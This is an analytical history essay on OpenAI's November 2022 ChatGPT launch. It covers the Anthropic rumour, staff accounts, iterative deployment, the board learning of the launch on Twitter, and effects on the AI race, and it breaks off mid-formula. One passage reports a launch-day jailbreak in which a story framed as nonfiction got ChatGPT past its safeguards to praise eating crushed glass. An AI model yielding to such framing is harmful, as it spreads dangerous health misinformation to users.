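OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT only about two weeks before the release, around the time Meta opened and closed its Galactica website. OpenAI already had a working chatbot, which had made little impression on most of the few dozen outsiders who had tried it. It also had a much stronger model, GPT-4, which it expected to release the following spring. According to journalists who spoke to unnamed insiders, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hurried the chatbot out because of rumours about Anthropic. Team members who have spoken on the record give other reasons.

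### How the chatbot began

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system that answered questions by searching the web. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) dates WebGPT to December 2021. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) that his team decided the next version should hold a conversation. He explained that people who ask a question usually want to ask another, and that the model sometimes needs to check what they meant.

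OpenAI built the chatbot on GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3 that finished training at the beginning of 2022, and worked on the chatbot for most of that year. It turned out to be good at helping programmers. Web search mattered less than the team had expected, because the model could already provide so much information without it. Schulman knew about Google's Meena and LaMDA, but thought they were more for fun, such as playing a character, than for practical work like improving his code.

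OpenAI put more effort into the instruction-following models that began with InstructGPT, because it was selling those to customers. Schulman came to think that chat was easier to teach than instruction-following. "Complete this text in a helpful way" was a vague task that confused both the model and the people who labelled its training data, but most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave. Early versions of the chatbot would write that they had sent an email, although they had no way to send one. Adding about 30 training examples in which the model wrote that it lacked such an ability largely fixed the problem, even for abilities that the examples did not cover.

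*The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), in *Fortune*, gives a similar account of ChatGPT's origin. One team thought a chatbot would be a good way to improve GPT-3, because people's replies constantly indicate whether the last answer was any good.

### GPT-4 and the plan for March 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to Schulman. After some instruction training, it occasionally gave amazing answers, but it also invented facts and sometimes produced what he called "pretty unhinged outputs". OpenAI could not yet release it, but the staff were so excited that they forgot about chat for a while.

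Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the same explanation to the venture capital firm a16z. She added that the company had decided to spend six months making GPT-4 safer and better at doing what users intended. Counting from August 2022, those six months would have ended in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March.

Reuters reported on 11 June 2026, in the article that Inside Retail reprinted, that some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant" based on the company's most advanced models while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials at one point considered launching the assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. The date fits Murati's six months, which makes the plan more credible. But GPT-4 did come out that March, so the sources may have remembered its actual release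 date and attached it to a plan that was vaguer at the time.

In the autumn OpenAI nearly gave up on the general chatbot. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that the people who tested it had not taken to it as the company had hoped, because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right training data. *Forbes* reported in February 2023, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that Altman and his colleagues had decided to shelve the general chatbot in favour of these specialised ones.

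The Verge describes a debate over whether to turn the chatbot into a tool for meetings, writing or coding. Schulman argued for keeping it general. None of these accounts explains whether the specialised tools were part of the super-assistant project or a separate effort, but according to all of them, a public launch of the GPT-3.5 chatbot was not OpenAI's priority that autumn.

### The rumour about Anthropic

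The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that the situation changed in mid-November 2022, when OpenAI heard a rumour that Anthropic would soon release a chatbot. According to Hao, Anthropic was not planning an imminent release.

Reuters also dates the rumours to mid-November, and reports that they led Altman to tell staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of its sources remembered the sudden pressure to "ship this in two weeks". Reuters does not say whether the rumours were true.

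Reuters reports that OpenAI learned Anthropic was working on a chatbot, while Hao reports a rumour that Anthropic was about to release one. Hao's account is more convincing on this point, because Anthropic's work on a chatbot should not have surprised OpenAI. Anthropic had described its assistant in a paper in April 2022 and published much of the training data.

Other evidence supports her claim that the rumour was wrong, including Anthropic's March 2023 explanation and Gwern's recollection that the company meant to let others move first. Anthropic did give some outside researchers access to Claude in 2022 and ran a closed beta that winter. Someone may have heard about preparations for a small test and assumed a public launch would follow. This is a guess, but it would explain how people with accurate information could have started a false rumour.

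Reuters probably exaggerates how much OpenAI built in those two weeks. It reports that Altman told staff to "develop" a chatbot, but Schulman's chatbot had existed for months and outsiders had already tried it. Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that much of the system was ready by then and that the team spent most of the time looking for safety problems.

### How good the evidence for the rumour is

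Reuters does not name the four people who described Altman's order, and "familiar with the matter" can include someone who heard about it from a colleague. The one person it quotes describes what "we" had to do, which suggests that this person was a staff member who had to meet the deadline.

Hao had been interviewing people at OpenAI for years. Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* mentions that an article she and Charlie Warzel wrote for *The Atlantic* in November 2023 drew on ten current and former employees, and that she was already working on a book. She and Reuters could easily share some sources, since few people would have heard Altman's reasons from Altman himself, and any reporter investigating the launch would have tried to reach them. Reuters' sources could also have read *Empire of AI*, which came out about a year before the Reuters article. The two accounts together are therefore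 weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be.

*The New York Times* had also investigated the launch by the end of 2023. According to The Verge, the newspaper reported that some team members worried competitors would release new chatbots before OpenAI did. It also reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after Altman approved the launch, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Reuters gave the same interval in its article more than two years later.

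*The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published in *The Atlantic* on ChatGPT's third anniversary, says Altman wanted to beat competitors and to see how people used the chatbot in the real world. Hao and Warzel had already covered the subject for the same magazine, so this article may partly rest on their interviews.

OpenAI may have reacted to competition in a similar way before Altman responded to a rumour about Anthropic. A former employee told Kahn that the company limited access to its image generator DALL-E 2 because it feared misuse, then quickly dropped the limits when Midjourney and Stability AI introduced rival products. OpenAI disputed this and said it had widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems.

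A stronger theory is that Claude inspired ChatGPT itself, not just the date of its launch. In an online discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 essay, a commenter guessed that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. The commenter gave this only about a 30% chance of being right and cited no witness.

Schulman's chronology makes the theory unlikely. His team began turning WebGPT into a conversational assistant in early 2022, before Anthropic trained the first Claude that spring. A demonstration of Claude could still have revived OpenAI's interest in the autumn, which is close to what Hao and Reuters describe. But they report rumours, and nobody has publicly confirmed that a demonstration happened.

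### The reasons OpenAI's staff have given

People who worked on ChatGPT have told the story of its launch many times. One of the earliest versions is MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), a set of interviews with the people who made it. None of the accounts in this table connects the launch with Anthropic:

| Account | Who spoke | Why OpenAI released the chatbot |
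|---|---|---|
| Kahn, January 2023 | Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and others | The expert chatbots had run into problems, so the general one was worth a try |
| *Forbes*, February 2023, quoted by Willison | Greg Brockman | The specialised tools had not caught on with staff, and products such as Stable Diffusion had made AI much more popular |
| MIT Technology Review, March 2023 | John Schulman, Jan Leike and colleagues | To collect feedback from the public |
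| a16z | Mira Murati | To collect feedback that would help make GPT-4 safer and more reliable |
| Patel, 2024 | John Schulman | No reason for the date |
| The Verge, December 2024 | Liam Fedus, Christina Kim, Nick Turley and Sulman Choudhry | Schulman and Altman thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly |

Turley, who became ChatGPT's head of product, also discussed the launch with Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, on the company's podcast in 2025. They did not mention Anthropic either.

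Murati's reason explains why OpenAI would want to release the chatbot before GPT-4. If GPT-4 was due in March, a November launch would leave more than three months to learn from users, while a February launch would leave very little time. But the need for feedback does not explain why OpenAI opened the chatbot to everyone or gave itself only two weeks to prepare. Murati also said the original idea was to get feedback from researchers, and OpenAI could have invited a few thousand of them and taken more time.

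Schulman seems to have sincerely believed in early release. When Patel asked him about far more powerful future systems, he said he hoped companies would keep releasing slightly better ones, provided that safety improved along with ability, rather than hold back and let a large amount of "potential energy" build up. This argument for iterative deployment would apply equally well to a chatbot in 2022. But it would also have applied in September or October, when OpenAI was concentrating on other things, so it cannot explain the change in November.

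The failure of the specialised tools explains why OpenAI changed its mind. Brockman described releasing the general chatbot as almost a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a long, desperate pass at the end of a game. *Forbes* also dated the reversal to November. This account could be true without any rumour, since a company may well return to a product it had put aside when the alternatives fail. But OpenAI could then have waited for GPT-4, as some of the team wanted, and Brockman's explanation includes no reason to finish by the end of the month.

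The mention of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, is more relevant to the rumour. It suggests that OpenAI was paying attention to what other companies had released and how the public had responded, which would have made it more likely to take a rumour about a rival chatbot seriously.

OpenAI may also have launched ChatGPT to attract investment. It was raising capital at the time, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of as much as $10 billion. Kahn wrote that a cynic might connect the fundraising with the launch, but OpenAI told him the timing was a coincidence. The low expectations inside the company support OpenAI's account, because few people would try to impress investors with a product they expected hardly anyone to use.

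### Whether the accounts contradict each other

Most of the accounts that leave Anthropic out are compatible with the rumour. Patel asked Schulman when he had realised that a chatbot would be useful and how the project had developed, but not why OpenAI launched it in November, so Schulman's silence about Anthropic is weak evidence against the rumour. An engineer could also remember the project as being about feedback and conversation without knowing much about what Altman had heard. Schulman did not respond when Reuters asked him for comment in 2026.

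The Verge's history conflicts more directly with Reuters, because Fedus and Kim credit the decision to Schulman. They recall that he and Altman both favoured an early release, but that Schulman had the deciding vote and made the final call about two weeks before the end of November. Reuters instead reports that Altman gave an order and the staff carried it out. Both accounts could be partly right, since Altman may have demanded a launch and Schulman, whose team had built the model, may have had to agree that it was possible. The Verge's interviewees also recall that Galactica's failure added to their doubts. Meta took Galactica's website down around 18 November, so the team was probably still arguing at about the time Altman is supposed to have settled the matter.

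The sources on both sides also had reasons to tell the story as they did. Murati and Brockman were senior OpenAI executives when interviewed. Saying that OpenAI wanted to learn from users makes it sound more responsible than saying it wanted to beat Anthropic, particularly when critics were accusing it of recklessness. Unnamed sources can be more candid, but some may dislike Altman, and readers cannot judge their motives. Reuters also published its article while OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to go public, and opened it with their rivalry.

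The short preparation time is the best argument for the rumour. Named and unnamed sources agree on a two-week rush, and The Verge reports that the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to finish. People seldom do that for an experiment that could just as easily start in January. Turley's more ordinary explanation is that he wanted to release the chatbot before the winter break and see afterwards what people had done with it. But that explains launching before the break better than it explains the sudden start in mid-November.

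The rumour probably determined when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but it was not the only reason for the launch. Schulman had already been thinking about a public release, and the company wanted feedback for GPT-4. Without the rumour, OpenAI would most likely still have released a chatbot by the spring of 2023, possibly with a better model.

### Doubts before the launch

Many people at OpenAI did not think the chatbot was good or interesting enough to release. Brockman told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it".

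One reason was that the technology seemed old. MIT Technology Review described it as two years old, roughly the time since GPT-3, though GPT-3.5 had finished training less than a year earlier. Jan Leike, who worked on making OpenAI's models follow human intentions, told the magazine that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman agreed that ChatGPT's raw abilities, as measured by standard tests, were not very different from those of the earlier models. He thought ChatGPT was better because it was easier to use, but that is hard to notice for someone who already knows how to get good answers from a language model.

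Schulman said in an interview for the University of California, Berkeley, that no one at OpenAI was very excited about ChatGPT because the company had already trained GPT-4, a much smarter model. Some of the team wanted to wait and build the chatbot on GPT-4, according to The Verge. Waiting would have given users a better first impression, but OpenAI would have lost the chance to learn from ChatGPT before releasing GPT-4.

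The trial with friends and family did little to change their minds. Schulman put the number of testers at 30 or 40, while The Verge reported about 50. Schulman told Manke that they basically liked the chatbot but that nobody raved about it. Turley emailed each tester daily to ask how it was going. Fedus recalled that about 10% of them used the chatbot every day. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

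One in ten testers used the chatbot every day, which the team later saw as a sign that it could last. At the time, the same figure could easily have been taken as a sign that it would not. A few testers had found many uses for it and most had not, a split that did not show in the averages. OpenAI's staff also knew the testers, who may have been more familiar with technology than the general public and more polite about the chatbot's faults. OpenAI had little other evidence of demand. It had demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention.

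The chatbot's faults were obvious. Fedus said it "couldn't even do arithmetic", and Kim said it tended to make things up. The team also considered chatbots an unpromising area of machine learning in which nobody had yet succeeded. Kim and Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted to launch something more polished, especially after seeing other companies' bots fail. The latest of these, Galactica, also tended to invent facts, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to be more aware of its limits.

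Murati told a16z that a week before the launch OpenAI was still worried the chatbot wasn't good enough. The day before the launch, Brockman told staff he expected no more than one Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, as Business Insider reported. In a poll on the company's Slack, most employees guessed it would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and when someone suggested a million, others called that wildly optimistic. *The Atlantic*, quoted by Willison (2023), reported that the highest guess in a betting pool on first-week users was 100,000. Altman expected more than most of his staff, but said afterwards that he would have predicted about a tenth of the excitement that followed.

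These forecasts help explain the hurried launch. If few people used the chatbot, a bad answer would embarrass OpenAI less than Galactica had embarrassed Meta, and the company could treat the release as a small trial, which is how it described ChatGPT to the public. Low expectations also made it less risky to act on an unconfirmed rumour. If Anthropic had no launch planned, OpenAI's staff would have given up a holiday, but the company would still have gained some feedback.

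Chen recalled on OpenAI's podcast that the night before the launch, the company still had to decide whether to go ahead.

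## What "research preview" meant, and who was told

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and a short Twitter thread by Altman. The label "research preview" implied that the chatbot was unfinished, that OpenAI wanted to learn from it and that the release was small. ChatGPT was unfinished, and OpenAI did use what it learned, but the release stopped being small within days.

### The announcement

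OpenAI (2022) wrote in its announcement that it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. It used the words "research preview" only once, to promise that ChatGPT would be free while the preview lasted. It set no end date, no limit on the number of users and no standard ChatGPT had to meet before it counted as finished. Altman, in his thread, which Willison reprinted, called ChatGPT "an early demo" and "very much a research release", but also predicted that language interfaces would be "a big deal".

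OpenAI had trained ChatGPT much as it trained InstructGPT, but on conversations. Trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with InstructGPT's training data, which it had converted into dialogue.

OpenAI openly acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong or nonsensical answers that sounded plausible, and listed three reasons this was hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer. Training it to imitate people could also mislead it, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the person writing the example knows. If a trainer confidently writes down the date of an obscure battle, a model that has never come across the date may learn to sound confident about dates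 it doesn't know.

ChatGPT could also claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It was long-winded, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked thorough. It usually guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking, and it sometimes followed harmful instructions or gave biased replies.

OpenAI relied on two main safeguards, RLHF and a filter called the Moderation API. It credited RLHF with substantially reducing harmful and untruthful output, but gave no figures for ChatGPT. The filter warned users about certain kinds of unsafe content or blocked it. OpenAI expected it to miss some of this content and to flag some harmless text.

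VentureBeat reported that a user got past both safeguards on the first day by asking for a story, in a nonfiction style, about the health benefits of crushed glass. Galactica had generated text on the same subject two weeks earlier. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, joked that ChatGPT had made Galactica unnecessary.

OpenAI gave users a way to report bad answers and mistakes by the filter. It particularly wanted examples of harm that could arise in ordinary use, and of risks it had not foreseen. Users could also enter a contest to win up to $500 in credits for OpenAI's API. The idea came partly from bug bounties, the rewards software companies pay outsiders for finding security flaws. These arrangements are good evidence that OpenAI wanted to learn from the release, since a company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to ask people to report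 its filter's mistakes.

### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI described ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment of AI systems. Altman added to the argument in a 2023 interview with *The Atlantic*, which the blog The Servitor quoted. Together, their statements amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Developers cannot find every fault in the laboratory. OpenAI hoped that users would report problems it did not already know about.
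2. Lessons from one system make the next one safer. OpenAI had based some of ChatGPT's safeguards on its experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code, and it planned to apply what it learned from ChatGPT to more capable systems.
3. Early systems do limited harm, and their developer can correct them. OpenAI promised regular updates but did not say outright that the harm would be limited. The argument needs this premise, because otherwise learning from mistakes could cost too much.
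4. Society needs time to adapt. Altman said OpenAI could have worked in private for five more years and built something "jaw-dropping", but the public would then have had no chance to prepare for the shock.

If all four are true, a series of small releases is safer than one large release after years of secrecy.

OpenAI could have given people access to ChatGPT gradually, much as it had released GPT-2 in stages. Even Amodei accepts that laboratory testing cannot reveal everything a model can do, but that does not mean a developer should go from a few dozen testers to the whole public in one step.

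ChatGPT was only a small advance in capability, but it widened access much more because people no longer needed to write software to use such a model. OpenAI's argument, which is mainly about capability, supports releasing a modest model before a powerful one, but it doesn't justify opening the modest model to everybody on the same day.

The idea of preparing society fits poorly with what OpenAI expected at the time. Most employees in the company's poll expected no more than 50,000 users, which is far too few to prepare the public. Altman gave the interview after ChatGPT had become famous, so he may have been describing the effect of the release more than his original reason for it. He made a similar argument in a January 2025 essay, writing that gradual release gives society time "to adapt and co-evolve with the technology".

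Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that essay in *OpenAI #10*. He thought iterative deployment had helped developers and society adapt, and guessed that it had been good for safety overall so far. But he also thought it drove the race forward, and that gradual change could stop people from noticing how much had changed. He did not believe developers could make superintelligent systems safe mainly by reacting to problems in present ones.

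His last objection is the most serious because it challenges the premises that lessons carry over and that harm stays limited. Both premises are reasonable for a chatbot that invents references, but much less certain for a system that could do great damage before anyone corrected it. The argument is therefore weakest for the systems that OpenAI ultimately wants to build.

### Risks to people outside the company

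In *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objected to companies testing their products "in the wild" on their users. It argued that developers should keep future products in the laboratory until they had fully tested them and made them safe. It also quoted Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi giving the industry's usual answer, that nobody can build the perfect product in a laboratory.

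A public launch is also hard to undo. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off at any time, but people would still have had the text they had already copied from it, and rival companies would still have known how much the public liked it.

People who used ChatGPT after reading a warning accepted some of the risk, but it also affected many people who had not chosen to take part, such as teachers who had to mark essays it had written. The Verge reported that many schools quickly banned the chatbot because they feared cheating, and that material it had made up later appeared in court filings. In her interview with Tech Policy Press about OpenAI's leadership crisis of November 2023, Hao complained more broadly that a tiny group of people was deciding the future of AI behind closed doors, while almost everyone else had "zero say".

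OpenAI replies that waiting has risks too, because the public will face a larger shock later if companies hold back. Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he took the long-term dangers seriously and still thought the only way to deal with them was to "ship product and learn".

Altman's reply is a good answer to the demand for complete testing, because nobody knows how to test a language model completely. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director and one of Altman's best-known critics, has described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry". But Altman's reply does not address the complaint about consent. OpenAI could have learned a lot from volunteers in a large private beta, which would have affected fewer bystanders and been easier to stop.

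### Expected and actual numbers of users

OpenAI's leaders told staff not to call the release a product launch. They called it a "low-key research preview", a phrase that soon became a joke inside the company and that employees put on laptop stickers, according to the November 2023 *Atlantic* article that Willison quoted.

In *Empire of AI*, Hao writes that OpenAI had prepared for 100,000 users. An earlier *Atlantic* article, which she co-wrote, gave 100,000 as the highest bet among staff, so the difference probably doesn't come from two reporters having different sources. Both accounts may be right, if OpenAI prepared for the highest bet, or one may misstate what the figure referred to.

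The guess of a million users in the Slack poll doesn't necessarily contradict *The Atlantic*, because it may have been a comment that nobody bet on. In every account, OpenAI expected far fewer users than it got.

Users in Japan crashed the servers within hours, while OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco were asleep. Brockman announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days, ten times the number OpenAI had reportedly prepared for. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported a million sign-ups the following week. The number of regular users may have been lower, since people could sign up, try ChatGPT once and never return.

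Estimates for the next few months vary more widely. The Verge reported more than 30 million users two months after the launch, while Hao has spoken of 100 million. They may have been counting different things, such as daily and monthly users. By either count, ChatGPT had become one of the most popular new services on the internet.

The forecasts suggest that OpenAI believed it was running a small trial. It could have kept the trial small by closing registration at 100,000. For weeks, many visitors saw a message that ChatGPT was at capacity, but only because the servers were full, not because OpenAI wanted time to study the results. The company chose to add users as fast as it could serve them. "Low-key" was no longer a fair description after that choice, even if it was an honest one on 30 November.

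### What employees knew

Many OpenAI employees who were not directly involved did not realise that ChatGPT had come out, and *The Atlantic* reported that these included people in safety roles. However, the team had red-teamed the chatbot before the launch, and Leike, a leading safety researcher, had helped to develop it. OpenAI thanked him in the announcement.

The report suggests that OpenAI had no company-wide safety review before the launch, because people in safety roles would have heard about one. OpenAI may have thought a review was unnecessary for a model so similar to those it already sold. But staff who monitor abuse would have had good reason to want notice of a free public chatbot, even if the underlying model was no more dangerous than the existing ones.

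### What the board knew

OpenAI's board had an unusual amount of responsibility. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later created a company with a cap on investors' profits to raise money. The non-profit's board still controlled that company. Hao told Tech Policy Press that some employees had joined because they believed the board could stop commercial work that threatened the mission.

In May 2024, Toner first described publicly how she learned of ChatGPT. She said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had received no advance notice and had "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Fortune (2024) reported that she gave this as one example in her wider claim that Altman had withheld information from the directors for years and sometimes lied to them.

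Toner repeated the account under oath two years later, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. Musk alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that jurors in Oakland, California, watched a recording of her testimony on 6 May 2026. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Toner had learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. Toner said this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

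Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) presented this as a sign of turmoil during preparations for the launch, but if Toner is right, the directors can only have complained afterwards. Zilis's testimony also suggests that they objected mainly to the lack of communication, so it is not evidence that they considered ChatGPT too dangerous to release.

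Both witnesses may have been biased. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and lost her board seat when he returned. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner had told the same story in 2024, long before the trial, and the two accounts support each other.

"The board" must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, because Altman and Brockman were also directors and both knew about the launch. This makes the complaint more precise, since the outside directors were supposed to supervise the executives.

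Altman gave his side in the Bloomberg interview with Josh Tyrangiel, a journalist OpenAI had invited to spend a few days with him. Tyrangiel said the company wanted to set the record straight on some matters (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Altman said he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the claim that he had not told the board. He agreed that he had not told the directors that ChatGPT would be "a huge deal". More generally, he denied being "sneaky" and said the company was moving so fast that the board had not understood the full picture.

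He did not say that he had told the outside directors about the launch. Perhaps he had mentioned a chatbot and thought that was enough, while Toner expected to hear that the company was about to release it. That would explain how both could believe their own accounts, but there is no public record of such a conversation. When Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. This was a general denial that did not address ChatGPT.

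Altman's best defence is that hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to matter. Company boards do not usually approve small trials, and OpenAI already sold similar models. However, he weakened this defence in the same interview. He reportedly remembered launching ChatGPT against the advice of his team, who told him it was "not ready" (Keegan, 2025, *Altman*). Mowshowitz noted that Altman also claimed to have expected it to do well from the start. If he overruled his staff because he expected a success, he had more reason to tell his board than if he had been approving a minor experiment.

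Altman did sometimes tell the directors about planned releases. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, he emailed them about publishing a small language model, roughly as capable as GPT-3, that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do it before Stability AI or another company did. He thought it would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email became public through the trial, and Willison quoted it in July 2026.

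The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI could never have recalled a model that people had downloaded, which gave the directors a stronger claim to hear about that plan. OpenAI also settled on ChatGPT's launch only two weeks beforehand, which may have been too late for a board meeting but left time to send an email. The October message shows that Altman could see a release as a way to weaken competitors, a motive OpenAI did not mention when it announced ChatGPT.

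### From preview to product

OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription, in February 2023, little more than two months after the launch. It also kept a limited free version. An April 2023 copy of OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT* (2022) shows the announcement filed under "Product", with a link to ChatGPT Plus above the sentence about the free research preview.

Such a quick change does not prove that the label was dishonest. OpenAI already had paying customers for its API, so it could introduce a subscription much faster than a research institute could have. It also used the feedback it had asked for, updating ChatGPT within weeks of the launch to address users' complaints, including the one about long-winded answers.

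But the preview had no clear end. OpenAI started charging for ChatGPT while it still had most of the faults listed in the announcement, without first publishing a report on what it had learned. ChatGPT's success also divided the company, according to Hao. Employees who wanted to build products saw proof that products could make money, while those who feared advanced AI saw people using ChatGPT in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways. *The Atlantic* reported that safety teams wanted to slow down and struggled to build a system to automatically ban repeat abusers.

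The warning in the "research preview" label also became less useful as the audience grew. Turley told The Verge that early adopters were comfortable with ChatGPT's limitations and knew to double-check its answers. He added that most people are not engineers and should be able to rely on ChatGPT like any other tool, which they still could not do two years after the launch.

OpenAI kept using the label after ChatGPT made it famous. In January 2025 it released Operator, a system that carries out tasks in a web browser, as a "research preview" for subscribers who paid $200 a month. By then the phrase meant that a product was unfinished but not necessarily free. That May, Altman promised another "low-key research preview" and said OpenAI would give it a better name than ChatGPT "in case it takes off".

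## Did holding back change the race?

Within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". On 21 December 2022, *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) summarised a *New York Times* report in which one Google executive said the response to such chatbots was make or break for the company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, moved teams from across the company onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT*. Google also asked its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help with its AI strategy (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). By early 2023, it reportedly wanted to add, within months, AI that generates text or images to every service with more than a billion users, and planned more than 20 AI products for that year (The Decoder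 relayed both reports).

Microsoft announced its new investment in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. Google announced Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft opened Bing chat to a waiting list the next day. Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. Microsoft then confirmed that Bing chat had been running on GPT-4. A week later Google began giving the public access to Bard.

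Whether the caution of 2022 affected any of this depends on what would have happened had a decision gone the other way. Nobody can test such claims directly, but evidence can support or weaken the inferences behind them. When the race began matters less than its pace. If it had started three months later and everything else had stayed the same, every later model would have arrived about three months later. A slower pace would have caused a delay that grew every year.

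### If Anthropic had released Claude in mid-2022

In the February 2026 podcast that NDTV quoted, Amodei said of the decision to wait, "Probably the world gained a few months." This is consistent with the dates, since Claude may have been ready three to eight months before ChatGPT came out.

But a finished model would not have been enough to start a race. OpenAI had been selling access to InstructGPT since January 2022 without alarming Google, so Anthropic would probably have needed a free public website, which would have been hard for such a small company to run. Anthropic first launched Claude to businesses and developers in 2023, and a similar launch in 2022 might have attracted little attention.

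People would also have had to like Claude. ChatGPT's success is good evidence that the demand existed, since public taste is unlikely to have changed much between August and November. The technology was also about the same age, since OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model that finished training in early 2022. But the assistant Anthropic had that spring was often evasive, and an evasive chatbot might have bored people who later enjoyed ChatGPT.

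It is much easier to believe that OpenAI would have responded. It was testing its own chatbot and, from August, had a trained GPT-4. If a rumour about Claude made it hurry, a real launch would have hurried it at least as much.

The weakest inference is that Anthropic could have served many users in 2022. If it could not, its restraint delayed the race by much less than the dates suggest, and perhaps not at all. Three months is also a safer upper estimate of the delay than eight, because the spring version of Claude may not have been ready for the public.

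Anthropic spent part of 2022 on its red-teaming study and Constitutional AI, but governments and schools couldn't use the delay because they did not know that anything was coming. Perrigo pointed out that ChatGPT made regulators pay attention to dangers Amodei had worried about for years. In July 2023, Amodei testified about those dangers to the United States Senate. An earlier launch might have brought forward both the race and regulators' attention.

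### If OpenAI had heard no rumour

OpenAI had considered launching its assistant alongside GPT-4, which came out on 14 March 2023. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 instead, so if the rumour about Anthropic caused the hurry, it brought the public launch forward by about three and a half months. Reuters suggested more broadly in June 2026 that without the rivalry between the two companies, the AI boom "might not have spread so quickly".

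The rumour probably determined ChatGPT's release date, but the 104-day figure also assumes that OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on schedule without ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted feedback from ChatGPT to improve GPT-4. Without that feedback, it might have released GPT-4 late, or on time but in a worse state. It would also have faced less pressure from competitors and investors to meet a date it had never announced.

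Microsoft could have shortened the delay, because Bing chat needed GPT-4 but not ChatGPT. If Microsoft had still opened Bing chat on 7 February, people would have had a powerful new chatbot 69 days after 30 November instead of 104. However, ChatGPT's popularity may have been one reason Microsoft launched Bing chat so soon. So 104 days is a reasonable central guess, but the delay could have been shorter or longer.

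It is harder to say whether a later start would have made the race calmer. ChatGPT was only a small advance on the models that OpenAI already sold, whereas a chatbot based on GPT-4 would have been a large advance on anything the public had used. John Schulman of OpenAI hoped companies would avoid this kind of build-up. Google would have reacted later, from further behind, and might have reacted even more strongly. Counting the 104 days as a pure gain means assuming that the larger surprise would not have made the race faster, and there is little evidence for that.

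### If Anthropic's restraint brought ChatGPT forward

One online commenter on Anthropic's March 2023 essay doubted that keeping Claude private had done much to prevent a race, since people at OpenAI seemed to have learned what Claude could do. In the commenter's view, Anthropic gave up the benefits of a launch and caused a race anyway.

If Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the race would probably have begun then, so holding it back delayed the race. But Anthropic failed to keep the project quiet, and that hastened the race. If Claude had stayed completely secret, or had never been built, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023.

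Another participant in the discussion ranked the options similarly, from the one that speeds up AI development least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it in public, and releasing it. This participant wanted Anthropic to get credit for avoiding the last two. Someone replied that an action can be very bad even if other actions would have been worse.

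Leaks usually matter because they show competitors that something is possible, but OpenAI already had a helpful chatbot. It didn't know when Anthropic would launch, and the rumour apparently misled it about that.

A simple formula shows why a doubtful rumour can be enough. Suppose OpenAI believed with probability $p$ that Anthropic would launch first. Let $B$ be what it would lose by coming second and $C$ the cost of launching before it was ready. An early launch makes sense when

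$$pB > C$$

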